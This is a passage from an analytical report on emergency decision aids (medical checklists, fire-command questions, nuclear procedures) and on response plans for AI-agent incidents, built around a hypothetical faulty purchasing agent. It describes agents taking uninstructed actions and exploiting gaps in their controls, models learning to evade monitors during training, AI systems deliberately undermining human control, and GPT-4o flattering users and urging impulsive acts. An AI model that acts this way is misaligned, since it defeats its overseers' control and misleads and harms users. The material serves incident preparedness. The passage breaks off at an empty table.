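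The trial measured whether teams took the recommended steps, not whether a patient would have survived. Those steps came from medical guidelines, and the checklists presumably cover much the same steps, so teams that read the checklists had an advantage. Hospitals want that advantage if the guidelines are sound. But the trial tested how well teams carry out a good plan, so it does not show how well they would cope with a wrong one.

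Two of the checklists were for an unexplained drop in blood pressure or oxygen, and one simulated crisis began with drops in both. Teams missed fewer steps with checklists in the group of scenarios that included this crisis. But the group also included heavy bleeding, so the result does not show separately how much checklists help when the cause is unknown. The researchers had also chosen the cause, so it was unknown only to the team.

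### Aids that nobody opens

Other simulator trials have mostly found benefits too, though some were much smaller. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams*, the plan for a study in emergency departments, summarises one trial in intensive care and one on a surgical ward. *Simulation-based randomized trial of medical emergency cognitive aids* (Sellmann, Alchab and colleagues, 2022) tested aids adapted from the Boston checklists on 80 teams of mostly early-career doctors. Half the teams received a folder of aids, and each team managed three heart emergencies.

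| Setting | Measure | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating room | Key steps missed | 23% | 6% |
| Surgical ward | Critical steps missed | 33% | 10% |
| Intensive care | Key steps completed | 7 | 9 |
| Junior doctors, heart emergencies | Critical steps missed or wrong | 60% | about 51% |

The junior doctors first saw the folder just before the simulation, and in 41 of 120 emergencies they didn't use it. In the 63 emergencies where a team used the right aid without a tutor having to intervene, the failure rate was 43%, or 17 percentage points lower than without aids. If the folder made no difference in the other 57, the expected improvement overall would be

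17 × 63 / 120 ≈ 9 percentage points

which is the improvement that Sellmann and colleagues found. The small overall effect may therefore be due mainly to teams that left the folder closed. It is also possible that the more careful teams were the ones that opened it, in which case the 17 points overstate what the aid can do.

In five emergencies, teams picked the wrong aid. The researchers report that these teams did worse than teams without any aid, but the scoring guaranteed this result because they had decided to give no points to teams that used the wrong aid. The teams mostly chose wrongly because they misread the patient's heart rhythm early on, and they then followed instructions for a problem the patient didn't have. Nuclear operators ran the same risk with event-based procedures.

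*Impediments to and impact of checklists on performance of emergency interventions*, a randomised trial in primary care, compared teams with and without three crisis checklists and found almost no benefit. The only improvement was faster treatment of dangerously low blood sugar. Many of the teams' problems were practical. They misused the adrenaline injector in 76% of cases, which an instruction to give adrenaline would not correct. The median time to give oxygen fell from 186 seconds in the first scenario to 96 in the second, perhaps because the teams had just practised.

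The benefit may also depend on who uses the aid. *Cognitive aids used in simulated resuscitation*, a systematic review, suggests aids for health professionals but not for members of the public, some of whom did worse with them. The reviewers rated the evidence behind both suggestions as weak.

Some of the Boston participants began with the checklist and put it down during the crisis. Others asked who should read it aloud, and whether to open it at the first sign of trouble or only when the team had run out of ideas. In the purchasing agent case, a comparable failure would be that nobody opens the event tree in the shared folder all Tuesday morning. The developer could name a reader beforehand who has no other task and who opens the tree as soon as the initiating event occurs. The hospitals that later adopted the checklists put two copies in each operating room and trained staff by running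 one simulated crisis without the checklists and another with them.

### Three questions for fire commanders

A more general aid prompts people to think before they act, whatever the emergency. In *Goal-Oriented Training Affects Decision-Making Processes in Virtual and Simulated Fire and Rescue Environments*, Cohen-Hatton and Honey (2015) taught British fire commanders to ask three questions before acting: "Why am I doing this?", "What do I expect to happen?" and "Are the benefits worth the risks?"

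The questions address a habit that Cohen-Hatton and other researchers had observed in helmet-camera recordings of 33 real incidents. After taking in the scene, commanders were more likely to act at once than to state a plan. Acting at once is often sensible but can be dangerous. A commander who learns that people are trapped may send a crew straight in, even though the smoke suggests that the fire will explode when air reaches it. Something else may have to be done before the rescue.

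In each of three experiments, the researchers randomly assigned commanders to about an hour of either standard training or training that included the questions. In the first, 46 commanders handled a house fire, a road collision and a fire in a rubbish skip in virtual reality. In the second, ten commanders handled the same incidents with real crews and equipment on a training ground. In the third, 24 commanders were called to a building that the researchers had set on fire.

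Commanders with standard training again tended to go straight from assessing the scene to acting. Those who had learned the questions did so much less often. The groups differed by 1.6, 2.8 and 1.9 standard deviations in the three experiments, where psychologists usually call 0.8 a large difference. The 2.8 is imprecise because it comes from only ten people. In virtual reality, commanders who had learned the questions also predicted how the incident might develop about 12 times each, compared with 5 for the others. At the live fire, they made about 5 predictions each and the others about 1. The training-ground experiment showed no clear difference in predictions.

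The questions did not clearly slow commanders down. Those who had learned them reacted to unexpected events slightly faster in the first two experiments and about a second slower at the live fire, but chance could explain all three differences. The last experiment had only 24 people, so it could have missed a real delay. A one-second delay would hardly matter to the purchasing agent's responders, whose decisions take minutes.

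It is less clear whether the commanders made better decisions, and Cohen-Hatton and Honey acknowledge that they did not measure this or whether communication improved. The researchers coded the recordings themselves and counted the plans that commanders expressed. The trained group had just practised explaining its reasons aloud, while commanders in the other group may have planned silently. Spoken plans are still useful because a colleague can object to them. In the virtual reality experiment, the tests began within an hour of training, so they cannot show whether the habit lasts.

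The question about risk had the least effect. In virtual reality, trained commanders mentioned their goals about 16 times each but risks and benefits only about twice, which was not clearly more often than the other group did. The risk question may matter most for the purchasing agent. The developer could require whoever orders a shutdown to say which customers it might harm before anyone carries it out.

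### Procedures that do not fit the accident

The Halden laboratory in Norway has a full simulator of a nuclear control room, where researchers can combine faults in ways that the emergency procedures weren't written for. *Operators' Autonomous Decisions During Emergencies* (Massaiu, 2016) reviews three studies of licensed crews in such accidents.

One simulated accident was based on an event at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona in 1993, when a tube broke in a steam generator and radioactive water leaked into the steam system. The procedure relied on radiation alarms to identify such a leak, but the alarms were off both times the operators reached that step. They had learned to follow procedures strictly and not to repeat steps. Eventually they worked out what had happened and deliberately switched to a different guideline, which gave them another chance to diagnose the leak.

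Nine of the 14 Swedish crews that faced a similar accident in the simulator departed from the procedure to reach the right instructions. In that study's two difficult accidents, most crews that departed from the procedures in this way completed the critical tasks in time, while crews that followed the procedures strictly failed them.

The next study involved five American crews from three plants. In one scenario, the reactor lost its normal means of removing heat. The two crews that followed procedures most strictly relied on emergency water injection for 137 and 118 minutes, compared with 57 to 96 minutes for the other three. Both strict crews, and none of the others, cooled the reactor so quickly that they put the vessel at risk. Stricter crews were not consistently faster either.

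These results do not prove that strictness caused the poor performance. The researchers designed the American scenarios so that literal compliance would cause trouble, and they did not randomly assign crews to follow procedures strictly or flexibly. Massaiu notes that less skilled crews often follow procedures mechanically when a situation overwhelms them, so weak skills may explain both the strictness and the problems. The studies do show that experienced people can follow a well-tested procedure carefully and still make an accident worse.

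Departing from the procedure is risky too. In the third study, researchers counted the deliberate actions that six Swedish crews took that the current step did not call for. About 60% of these actions helped. Crews with higher overall ratings did not depart from the procedure more often, but more of their departures worked. The researchers attributed the bad departures mainly to a weak understanding of the physics and of how the plant behaves in unusual accidents.

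*Biased Decision Making in Realistic Extra-Procedural Nuclear Control Room Scenarios* (Andersen, Kozin and Maier, 2018) reanalysed recordings of what appear to be the same five American crews. In one accident, two steam generators were leaking, but the larger leak hid the smaller one. All five crews initially tried to get samples that could have revealed both leaks, but four gave up after starting the emergency procedures. The crew that kept looking spoke of the "ruptured steam generator or generators" and scored 4.7 out of 5. In the lowest-scoring crew, two members suggested testing the other generator, but their supervisor disagreed and the crew dropped the idea.

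Andersen and colleagues suggest that because the symptom-based procedures did not require a diagnosis, they discouraged crews from looking for other explanations. The purchasing agent's event tree could have the same effect. After stopping every copy, the responders may settle for the questions in the tree and never ask whether the agent also changed customers' stock records.

The reanalysis provides weaker support for looking beyond the procedure in the other accident, which had leaks that nobody could seal off. The two crews that searched hard for the leaks averaged 4.0 and 2.5, while the two that didn't search averaged 2.3 and 2.0. But two of the three scores in each average were for finding leaks, so crews that didn't search were bound to do badly. Searching did not slow the crews down, but it did not clearly improve the third score, which was for cooling the reactor. The crews that searched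 scored 4 and 1 on it, and the others scored 4 and 3.

The Halden studies support letting responders depart from a decision structure under some conditions. Health offices that break the two-yes rule in Annex 2 make a similar choice, and those departures also seemed to help. In the purchasing agent case, anyone who wants to skip a step could state why, what they expect to happen and which observation would show they were wrong. Someone who understands the system well should be available to object.

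After an incident, the developer also has to decide how to interpret any departure from the procedure. Managers who believe that a procedure should cover every situation will rewrite it. Those who consider improvisation more dangerous than a gap in the procedure will retrain people to follow it more closely. Those who see the procedure as support for judgement will teach people more about the system. Massaiu favours a larger role for judgement, and notes that simulator training often covers only the first hour, when procedures are most detailed. The developer therefore has reason to rehearse Wednesday's decision to restore the agent as well as Tuesday's shutdown.

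### A structured method that did not help

After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the invasion of Iraq in 2003, intelligence agencies in several countries adopted structured techniques to reduce errors of judgement. One of the best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses. An analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then rates from −2 to +2 how consistent each piece of evidence is with each explanation. The analyst adds up only the negative ratings, and the explanation with the fewest points against it ranks as most likely.

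Suppose the purchasing agent's responders have five pieces of evidence and two possible causes:

| Evidence | Friday's update | Stolen password |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | 0 |
| 2 | +2 | 0 |
| 3 | +2 | +1 |
| 4 | +2 | 0 |
| 5 | −2 | −1 |
| Total of negative ratings | −2 | −1 |

The method favours the stolen password, although four pieces of evidence strongly fit the update and almost nothing supports a theft. This might be right if the fifth piece of evidence made the update impossible, but a rating of −2 means only that it fits the update badly. In most incidents, a single poor fit doesn't rule out an explanation.

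Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, tested the method on 50 British intelligence analysts. They randomly assigned half to be trained in the method and use it, while the other half worked in their own way and were trained afterwards. The analysts had to judge which of four invented tribes a detained man belonged to. They knew each tribe's size and how common 12 characteristics were in it, so the researchers could calculate the correct probabilities (8%, 15%, 46% and 31%).

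Analysts using the method were off by 26 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for the others. Random numbers would have been off by 33. The group without the method did better by 0.43 standard deviations, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in seven. The trial therefore showed no sign of the expected benefit, but it does not show that the method did harm. The two groups were about equally good at ranking the tribes from most to least likely.

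The method did help analysts judge which evidence was useful. Their ratings of the clues correlated at 0.68 with the clues' true usefulness, compared with 0.17 in the other group. However, within the trained group, analysts who rated the clues better did not give more accurate probabilities. They may have recognised the useful evidence but lost its benefit by ignoring everything that supported an explanation.

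A simple correction worked better than the training. Each analyst's probabilities for the four tribes should have totalled 100%, but the totals averaged 177% with the method and 154% without it. Adjusting each analyst's figures to total 100% reduced the average error by 35%. Averaging the adjusted figures of all 50 analysts brought the reduction to 61%.

The other group also had some structure, because the researchers asked it to consider all four explanations, name the most useful evidence and explain why it had rejected the alternatives. Analysts worked alone with exact figures, which responders to an AI incident rarely have. The result is most relevant to the search for a cause, which the purchasing agent's responders can postpone until they consider restoring the agent. They could then use a table to compare the update with a stolen password as possible causes, but they should count the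 evidence on both sides.

### Experts who recognise what to do

In 1989, the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues published an analysis of American fire commanders' recollections of their decisions. As Cohen-Hatton and Honey recount, the commanders often went from assessing a fire to acting without appearing to compare options. In Klein's account, known as recognition-primed decision making, an experienced commander recognises a familiar kind of situation, and this brings a workable action to mind. The process resembles satisficing, in which people take the first option that is good enough. If Klein is right, asking such a commander to fill in a loss table would waste time and might not improve the choice.

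The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, known for research on errors of intuition, later worked with Klein on when people should trust such expertise. Andersen and colleagues summarise their two conditions. The signs people rely on must reflect real patterns, and the environment must be regular enough for people to learn them. Otherwise, people can't tell whether their actions lead to good or bad results, and long experience may bring confidence without skill. Andersen and colleagues think a nuclear control room meets these conditions because the plant responds consistently and operators can see the effects of their actions.

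The purchasing agent's engineers probably meet them for minor faults. An engineer who investigates each disputed order soon learns whether a typing error or a faulty stock record caused the dispute, and after a few hundred cases may well recognise the usual causes at a glance.

An engineer may see only one or two serious incidents in a career, and software that changes every Friday can make the lessons of the last one obsolete. Feedback is also poor, because a shutdown can hide whether the fault would have spread. The engineer's feeling on Tuesday morning that the trouble will stay at three businesses therefore deserves little weight unless it rests on something others can check.

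The engineer may not notice the difference. Andersen and colleagues write that experts often act as if their skill applies fully in a situation that only resembles the one they learned in. The American crews at Halden were using a simulator modelled on a Swedish plant. Some declined to search for leaks, which Andersen and colleagues suggest might have been the right choice at their own plants. An engineer who has handled a thousand ordinary disputes could likewise treat the first orders affected by a systemic fault as more ordinary disputes. A trigger such as ten disputes an hour helps because it does not depend on anyone sensing that something is wrong.

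### Real emergencies and unfamiliar ones

None of these experiments shows that an aid led to better results in a real emergency. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* explains that researchers have mainly studied crisis checklists in simulators because medical emergencies are rare and unexpected. There is strong evidence that the World Health Organization's checklist for routine surgery reduces deaths and complications. But teams use that checklist at planned pauses in every operation, when they have time to read and the steps rarely change.

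A trial in real emergencies would have to be very large. Suppose 10% of patients die in a type of crisis and a checklist would reduce this to 8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, researchers would need about 3,200 crises with the checklist and 3,200 without it. In the Boston trial, 106 simulated crises were enough because researchers scored many steps in each one, and the checklists had a large effect on those steps.

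The three fire questions may transfer better to unfamiliar incidents than a list of steps, because the questions do not assume a particular cause. Each of the virtual scenarios included two unusual events, such as the failure of the water supply, but house fires and road collisions are still familiar to fire commanders. The Halden accidents were further from what the crews had trained for, and the crews that did best combined the procedure with their own search for information, which they could do because they understood the plant. Probably no one understands an AI agent as well, so responders' departures from the plan might fail more often.

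An AI developer could run a more direct test than these researchers did. Using the test copies and invented suppliers from its shutdown rehearsals, it could give 20 teams two incidents each, one that the event tree covers and one that it does not. All the teams would have the same dashboards and telephone numbers, but only ten would have the tree. Someone who did not write the tree should choose the uncovered incident, and the teams should not know that the tree leaves one out. The developer could then count the unwanted orders that reached the invented suppliers and the hours when clinics could not order, which are the results its customers care about.

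## Response plans for AI incidents and the exercises that test them

A developer that wants to give its teams an event tree can draw on published plans for AI incidents. *Deployment Corrections*, an early framework from 2023, listed five measures for a model already in use. According to a summary by the security blog RockCyber, a developer can restrict particular users, limit how often people use the model, switch off a capability or feature, forbid certain uses, or shut the model down. RockCyber adds that someone has to approve these measures in advance, because otherwise staff would have to hold a meeting before they could act.

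If the purchasing agent's developer had settled this last year, the head of operations could require human approval at all 400 businesses by 9:05. But the list doesn't help with choosing between human approval and a shutdown, or with deciding when to lift either measure. Later plans address some of these questions.

### The US practices of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents that happen while a developer is training or evaluating AI agents. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote them with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The title uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. According to ExecutiveGov, a recent executive order directs federal agencies to use the new term in official communications.

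The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that CISA was thinking particularly of unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. The practices may also apply to companies that deploy agents, such as the purchasing agent's developer, though the agencies did not write them mainly for such companies.

The National Law Review sets out two new definitions. A control incident is one in which an agent takes significant actions it was not instructed to take, and these compromise the limits an operator has set on its task or the measures that keep people in charge of it. A control near miss is an event that carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. Unauthorised payments and messages to outsiders can count even if nobody has broken into a computer. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer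 system is the target, a control incident originates with the AI system.

An action is "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. This makes the purchasing agent's unwanted orders hard to classify. If Friday's update led the agent to place them on its own, they are a control incident. If the agent followed a sentence planted in a catalogue, or an intruder with a stolen password told it what to buy, the agencies would treat the orders as instructed. The orders are even harder to classify if the stock software was faulty, because the agent may have followed its instructions exactly but with the wrong numbers.

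The distinction helps people learn from incidents afterwards. Anyone studying why agents exceed their instructions would get misleading figures from a database that also counted every successful attack. The distinction is much less useful during an incident, when nobody knows the cause. The same problem led nuclear operators to adopt symptom-based procedures.

The difficulty matters little if the first steps are the same either way, as most would be here. It could matter a great deal in a company that assigns control incidents to one team and cyberattacks to another, because each team might wait for the other to take the case. The developer can avoid this by defining the initiating event without specifying its cause and classifying the incident later.

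### Preparation and detection

The practices cover five stages: preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. During preparation, operators give each agent only the access its task requires, limit its network connections to an approved list, and build ways to stop it quickly. The agencies tell them to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in these controls. Operators also run drills and score incidents by severity. They assess the risks before a training run, evaluation or deployment, and begin it only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk.

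To detect incidents, operators write down what each agent is allowed to do, then monitor the model, the software around it, the computer it runs on and the network. Agents must not be able to reach the monitors or their logs. People and AI systems test the monitors beforehand by trying to defeat them.

The agencies also suggest canaries, which are decoys placed where an agent has no reason to go. The purchasing agent's developer could create a fictitious supplier that no customer uses. Any order to that supplier would be a clear sign of trouble, whereas a rise in disputes could have an innocent cause. But the decoy would not detect bad orders to real suppliers, so the developer would still need to count disputes.

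### Shutdown and evidence

When an agent takes an unintended action, operators shut down the affected run automatically and pause similar agents. They then revoke the credentials it used, rebuild any environment it compromised and remove anything that could let the activity resume. The agencies want shutdown policies to cover failed controls and monitor outages as well as unintended actions. An operator who can no longer see what an agent is doing therefore has a reason to stop it, even without evidence of harm.

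This rule is sensible in a laboratory, where a pause mainly wastes time and computing power. A pause does more harm once customers depend on the agent. The purchasing agent places about 2,000 orders an hour, so a half-hour monitor outage would hold up about 1,000 of them, including some from clinics. During an outage, the developer could require human approval for each order instead of stopping the agent. If each approval took two minutes, each business would spend about five minutes on them, which most could probably spare.

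Under the evidence rules, operators keep the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), earlier saved versions, the environment it ran in, the logs, and any actions that the controls rejected. The rejected actions show whether an agent made a single mistake or got one order through after 200 blocked attempts, which are different problems. People verify the key facts, and operators cross-check them with AI models from a different family, which are less likely to have the same fault.

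Preserving evidence can conflict with containing the agent. Rebuilding a compromised server erases what was on it, but copying it first takes time, during which the agent might continue to act. The purchasing agent's responders could disconnect each server from the network, copy it and then rebuild it. They should also decide beforehand how long to keep the copies. The National Law Review warns that the evidence rules may conflict with privacy obligations, and a clinic's orders can reveal a lot about its patients.

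### Conditions for restarting

The restart conditions are the most specific part of the practices. Operators rebuild from verified copies of the model, code and tool settings, and fix or report any weakness the agent exploited. They check that the monitors, logs, network limits, permissions and shutdown mechanisms work. They verify that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's recorded actions. Finally, they document the decision to restart and the remaining risk.

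The replay is a good success criterion because it shows whether the controls catch the recorded actions, but it tests them against only one sequence. If the developer blocks the three suppliers that received most of Tuesday's unwanted orders, the new rule might catch most of the recorded orders but miss orders that the same fault sends to a fourth supplier. A better test would also vary the suppliers, quantities and times.

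Neither the National Law Review nor The Vanguard USA mentions how long the checks must hold before a restart, but the ESBWR criteria specified a duration. An operator following the practices would have to choose a duration and be ready to defend it.

If an incident happens during training, operators must also avoid teaching the model the wrong lesson. If they penalise it only when a monitor catches a forbidden action, the model might learn either to avoid the action or to avoid detection. The agencies therefore ask operators to design a recovery that neither reinforces the behaviour nor makes it harder to detect in future.

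### Customers and others outside the laboratory

In the TechRadar opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 unauthorised actions by agents in training or evaluation that four AI developers disclosed between July and October 2026. About half reached an outside organisation that was not training or evaluating an agent at the time. The executive promotes the kind of protection that security companies sell, but the piece's main criticism is fair.

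For example, under the practices, an AI developer should revoke the credentials it controls. In the purchasing agent's case, suppliers control many of the credentials because they issued a login to each customer. The developer can delete its copy of a password, but only the supplier can make the password stop working, so the event tree requires evidence that suppliers' systems refuse the old credentials.

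Outsiders also hold records that an agent cannot easily alter, but they may not keep them long enough. The executive notes that organisations typically keep logs for 90 days, while Google took about four months to confirm one breach. An affected company could have deleted the relevant logs before anyone told it to check them.

The agencies ask operators to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, and to share timelines and transcripts with those organisations' responders. But a clinic or supplier must still work out what to do with this information. The National Law Review expects the practices to become a benchmark for judging whether companies acted reasonably, which would give developers a reason to agree on these tasks with their customers in advance.

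### Seeing the problem and stopping only that part

Other guides focus on organisations that use AI. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) published its *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) as part of its work to prepare cybersecurity teams for new threats. Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) wrote its guide for senior managers and policymakers as well as response teams. The guide sets out what they should consider rather than a list of best practices.

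In its guide, Japan AISI assumes that incidents are inevitable. It warns that if people cannot see why an AI system acts as it does or control its abnormal behaviour, they may fail to work out how far an incident has spread, and may then suspend far more than they need to. It therefore evaluates systems by their observability and controllability, meaning whether people can see what a system is doing and contain it.

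The purchasing agent's developer needs both. Suppose the fault affects only the 90 businesses that use one brand of stock software. If the developer can identify those copies and pause them separately, the other 310 businesses can keep ordering. If it can identify them but has only one switch for all 400 copies, it has to pause every copy to stop the fault, and it will probably do the same if it has separate switches but doesn't know which copies are faulty.

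### Automatic stops and graduated escalation

The right response may also depend on whether an AI system is working against the people trying to stop it. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Ross Gruetzemacher of Wichita State University distinguishes accidental loss of control, where systems might interact too quickly for people to intervene, from adversarial loss of control, where an AI system intentionally undermines human control.

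For accidents, Gruetzemacher proposes circuit breakers, automatic stops that people install beforehand and can reset quickly. Stock exchanges use them to halt trading when prices fall sharply. If a breaker fails, it should leave the AI systems disconnected. After a reset, the systems should run in a restricted safe mode until someone confirms that the threat is gone.

For adversarial cases, Gruetzemacher proposes a series of increasingly severe steps, modelled partly on Cold War plans for nuclear crises. Each step needs authorisation from more senior people than the last, and responders keep it in force until they verify that the threat is over. The mildest measures affect at most one data centre. The next class includes shutting down networks or computing over a wider area. The most severe measures shut down critical infrastructure such as electricity, and doing so could harm billions of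 people.

Gruetzemacher considers circuit breakers generally unsuitable for the most severe class because a false alarm would do too much damage. The same trade-off exists on a small scale for the purchasing agent, whose trigger of five disputes an hour would cause about nine false alarms a year. Pausing every copy for an hour each time would delay about 18,000 of the year's five million orders. If the agent stopped for a full day each time, businesses would have to place 180,000 orders by hand. A sensitive trigger is therefore practical only if people can restart the agent quickly.

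The proposal's main weakness is that responders have to know which kind of incident they face. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside the framework, and acknowledges that closely connected systems can appear adversarial without any intent. Responders who mistake an accident for an attack would keep a stop in place longer than necessary, while those who mistake an adversarial system for an accident could reset it too quickly and face the same problem again.

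For a purchasing agent, the second mistake is probably worse. The developer could stop the agent automatically but require a named person to approve the reset after seeing evidence about the cause. This default does not work for a national power cut, because people could die with every extra hour without electricity. Gruetzemacher requires very high confidence before anyone cuts the power, but doubts that responders could reach it quickly. They would then have to make the most damaging decision without enough evidence.

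The framework covers only cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader definition, in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI and the consequences may be catastrophic. The purchasing agent's 41 orders would not meet either definition, though they might be a control incident under the US practices. A company that adopts several plans should decide in advance which one applies first.

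### Which decisions the plans specify

The table compares three sets of advice by the parts of a decision structure. The first row is based on the accounts in the National Law Review and The Vanguard USA.

| Plan | Initiating event | Success criterion | Time limits | Owner of each decision | Rule for returning to service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US practices | Unintended activity, a failed control, or a monitor outage or tampering | Controls work and would have caught the incident | None mentioned | Senior leaders for starting and resuming; none mentioned for other decisions | Restart after the checks, with the remaining risk on record |
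| Gruetzemacher's proposal | Loss of control that is extremely costly to reverse | Verified end of the threat, without a measurable test | None for the response | More senior people for more severe steps, without named offices | Safe mode first, full service after verification |
| Advice to deployers in TechRadar | A departure from the agent's usual behaviour | Monitors would have caught the actual sequence | None for decisions | An owner for each agent, but not for each decision | Replay the incident and review every permission |

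All three have a rule for returning to service, but none gives a time limit for a decision. A national agency cannot know that a supplier's vans leave at noon, so it could not have chosen the 11:00 limit in the purchasing agent's event tree. But it could ask each company to find out when harm from an incident would become hard to reverse, and to set a decision deadline before then.

Naming an owner also depends partly on the company. "Senior leadership" might mean one person in a small company and a committee of twelve in a large one. If the committee meets on Fridays, a rule requiring its approval could keep the agent off for days after the checks are complete. A company adopting the practices should name one person and a deputy.

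### Planning for capabilities instead of predicted crises

Governments must decide what to prepare long before they know what kind of AI crisis they will face. An influenza pandemic was at the top of the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but planners did not anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026) proposes that governments ask what capabilities they would need across many different crises, without ranking the crises by likelihood.

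Their library of scenarios covers loss of control, concentration of power, and biological and cyber threats that involve AI. For each of these four threats, the researchers choose three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intends the outcome, and look for scenarios that cover the eight possible combinations. Because they want variety, they give unlikely combinations as much attention as likely ones.

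They then list 65 capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing a deployed system. For each capability in each scenario, a rater first judges whether it meets a need in the crisis, whether a competent government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. The rater also scores the capability's effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales.

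A government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings. One rule favours capabilities that help in many scenarios without serious side effects. In a pilot, mobilising the responsible institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under this rule and most others. The order changed when the researchers counted only capabilities that could alter the course of a crisis. Mobilising institutions qualified in about one of 28 scenarios, compared with about nine for containing deployed systems. Coordination may therefore help in most crises but rarely be enough to end one.

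Responding to some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities in the pilot. If a government had an independent 90% chance of having each one ready, it would have all 12 only about 28% of the time. A government that reported being "90% prepared" could be more likely to fail than succeed in such a scenario.

The pilot is too small to support a reliable ranking of capabilities. Mengesha and colleagues did the ratings themselves, covered only 13 of their 65 capabilities, and rated none more than twice. The choice of scenarios also affects the results, even though nobody assigns probabilities to the scenarios. Of 15 scenarios that the US government once used for national planning, 12 involved terrorism, so the resulting list favoured capabilities for countering terrorism.

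The method also sets no triggers for action. It can show that a government should acquire the legal power to shut down a data centre, but not when to use it. An event tree is useful for deciding when. The purchasing agent's developer could use both methods. It could first list what it needs whatever the cause of an incident, such as current telephone numbers for the 60 customers who run their own copies of the agent, and then write the conditions for calling them.

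### What responders told NIST

On 14 May 2026, more than 400 people from government, companies, universities and civil society attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents. According to MeriTalk, participants warned that automated attacks and agent failures may develop faster than people can respond. This supports automatic stops for the first minutes of an incident, though the warning is based on professional opinion rather than a measured comparison.

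Security teams often contain an intrusion by disconnecting one computer, but ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* notes that an agent may also be able to act through other tools and services. Participants therefore wanted ways to contain an agent by withdrawing its permissions. For the purchasing agent, this would mean removing its right to send orders from any machine, instead of finding each machine it runs on.

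Investigators may also struggle to reproduce an incident, because an AI system can produce different outputs under similar conditions. If the agent places an unwanted order in one of every 20 attempts to recreate Tuesday's events, ten attempts would all look normal about 60% of the time. Replaying the recorded orders tests the controls more dependably, because the orders stay the same, but it cannot show whether the agent still has the fault.

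A model's developer, a cloud provider and a reseller may each hold part of the evidence, and a customer may have no right to see any of it. Participants asked for contracts that guarantee prompt notification, audits and access to evidence. They also recognised that saved prompts and outputs can contain sensitive information. A clinic could negotiate these terms when it buys the purchasing agent, but would have much less bargaining power once an incident has begun.

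NIST plans to revise its general guide to cybersecurity incidents. It is considering one part for attacks on AI systems and another for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. Responders who don't yet know whether an incident is an attack would need both parts to start with the same steps, or a short common procedure to follow first. NIST has set no deadline for the revision.

### What tabletop exercises can reveal

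Workshop participants also called for tabletop exercises about agent failures, in which responders talk through an invented incident. A facilitator announces one development at a time, and the responders explain what they would do, who would do it and what information they would need.

Suppose the purchasing agent's developer holds an exercise. The facilitator announces that a supplier has received an unapproved order. The head of operations wants to ask all suppliers to hold their goods, but the sales director says that only account managers may contact them. Then a lawyer asks whether the developer may tell a supplier about a customer's order. In ten minutes, the team has found two obstacles that it can remove before a real incident.

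CISA ran its first AI tabletop exercise in 2024, a four-hour session about an attack on an AI-enabled system. SecurityWeek reports that more than 50 AI experts from government and industry took part at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise* lists the main aims of these exercises: to explore how organisations share information, examine how companies respond to a multi-stage incident, find weaknesses in existing plans, and assess what government, industry and international participants need from one another.

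In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, runs 60-minute role-playing exercises that include AI failures that no attacker caused. In one exercise, a data scientist discovers bias in a tool for detecting fake videos while officials are using it to assess a video with grave geopolitical consequences (In-Q-Tel, 2026). There is no intruder to remove, and switching off the tool would not settle whether the video is real. In-Q-Tel, which offers organisations a guidebook on AI failures, concludes that few are prepared for them.

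A discussion is less informative about whether people can carry out their decisions. Participants can say "we would call the 60 customers" without finding out that nine of the phone numbers are wrong. Carrying out a decision may be harder than making it, as with the venting at Fukushima. The developer should therefore follow the discussion with a drill in which people make the calls and stop test copies of the agent.

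CISA's stated aims also don't include comparing ways of making decisions. If everyone discusses the same incident with the same plan, an observer cannot tell whether a different plan would have led to better choices. Even if two groups use different plans, one may do better because its members are more capable.

Organisers could test whether an event tree helps by giving one to half the tables in an exercise, chosen at random, as researchers do in simulator trials. Fifty experts could form eight tables of six, with two people left to run the exercise. Someone who did not know which tables had the tree would then rank the eight tables' decisions. If the tree made no difference, the four tables that had it would take the top four places only about once in 70 exercises. That result would be good evidence that the tree improved what people decided at the table, though only a drill could show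 whether they would have stopped the orders in time.

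## What responders did in three AI incidents

Between April 2025 and October 2026, OpenAI, X and Anthropic each had to respond after an AI system misbehaved in public or on other people's websites. The company responsible for such an incident usually writes most of the record. A tabletop exercise can present one invented incident to eight tables of people, but a real incident happens only once, so any claim that a prepared decision structure would have helped is an inference. That inference is easy to make afterwards, when everyone knows which early signals mattered.

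### OpenAI's rollback of an over-agreeable model

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version was sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that it supported delusions and destructive ideas.

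| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI knew | What it did |
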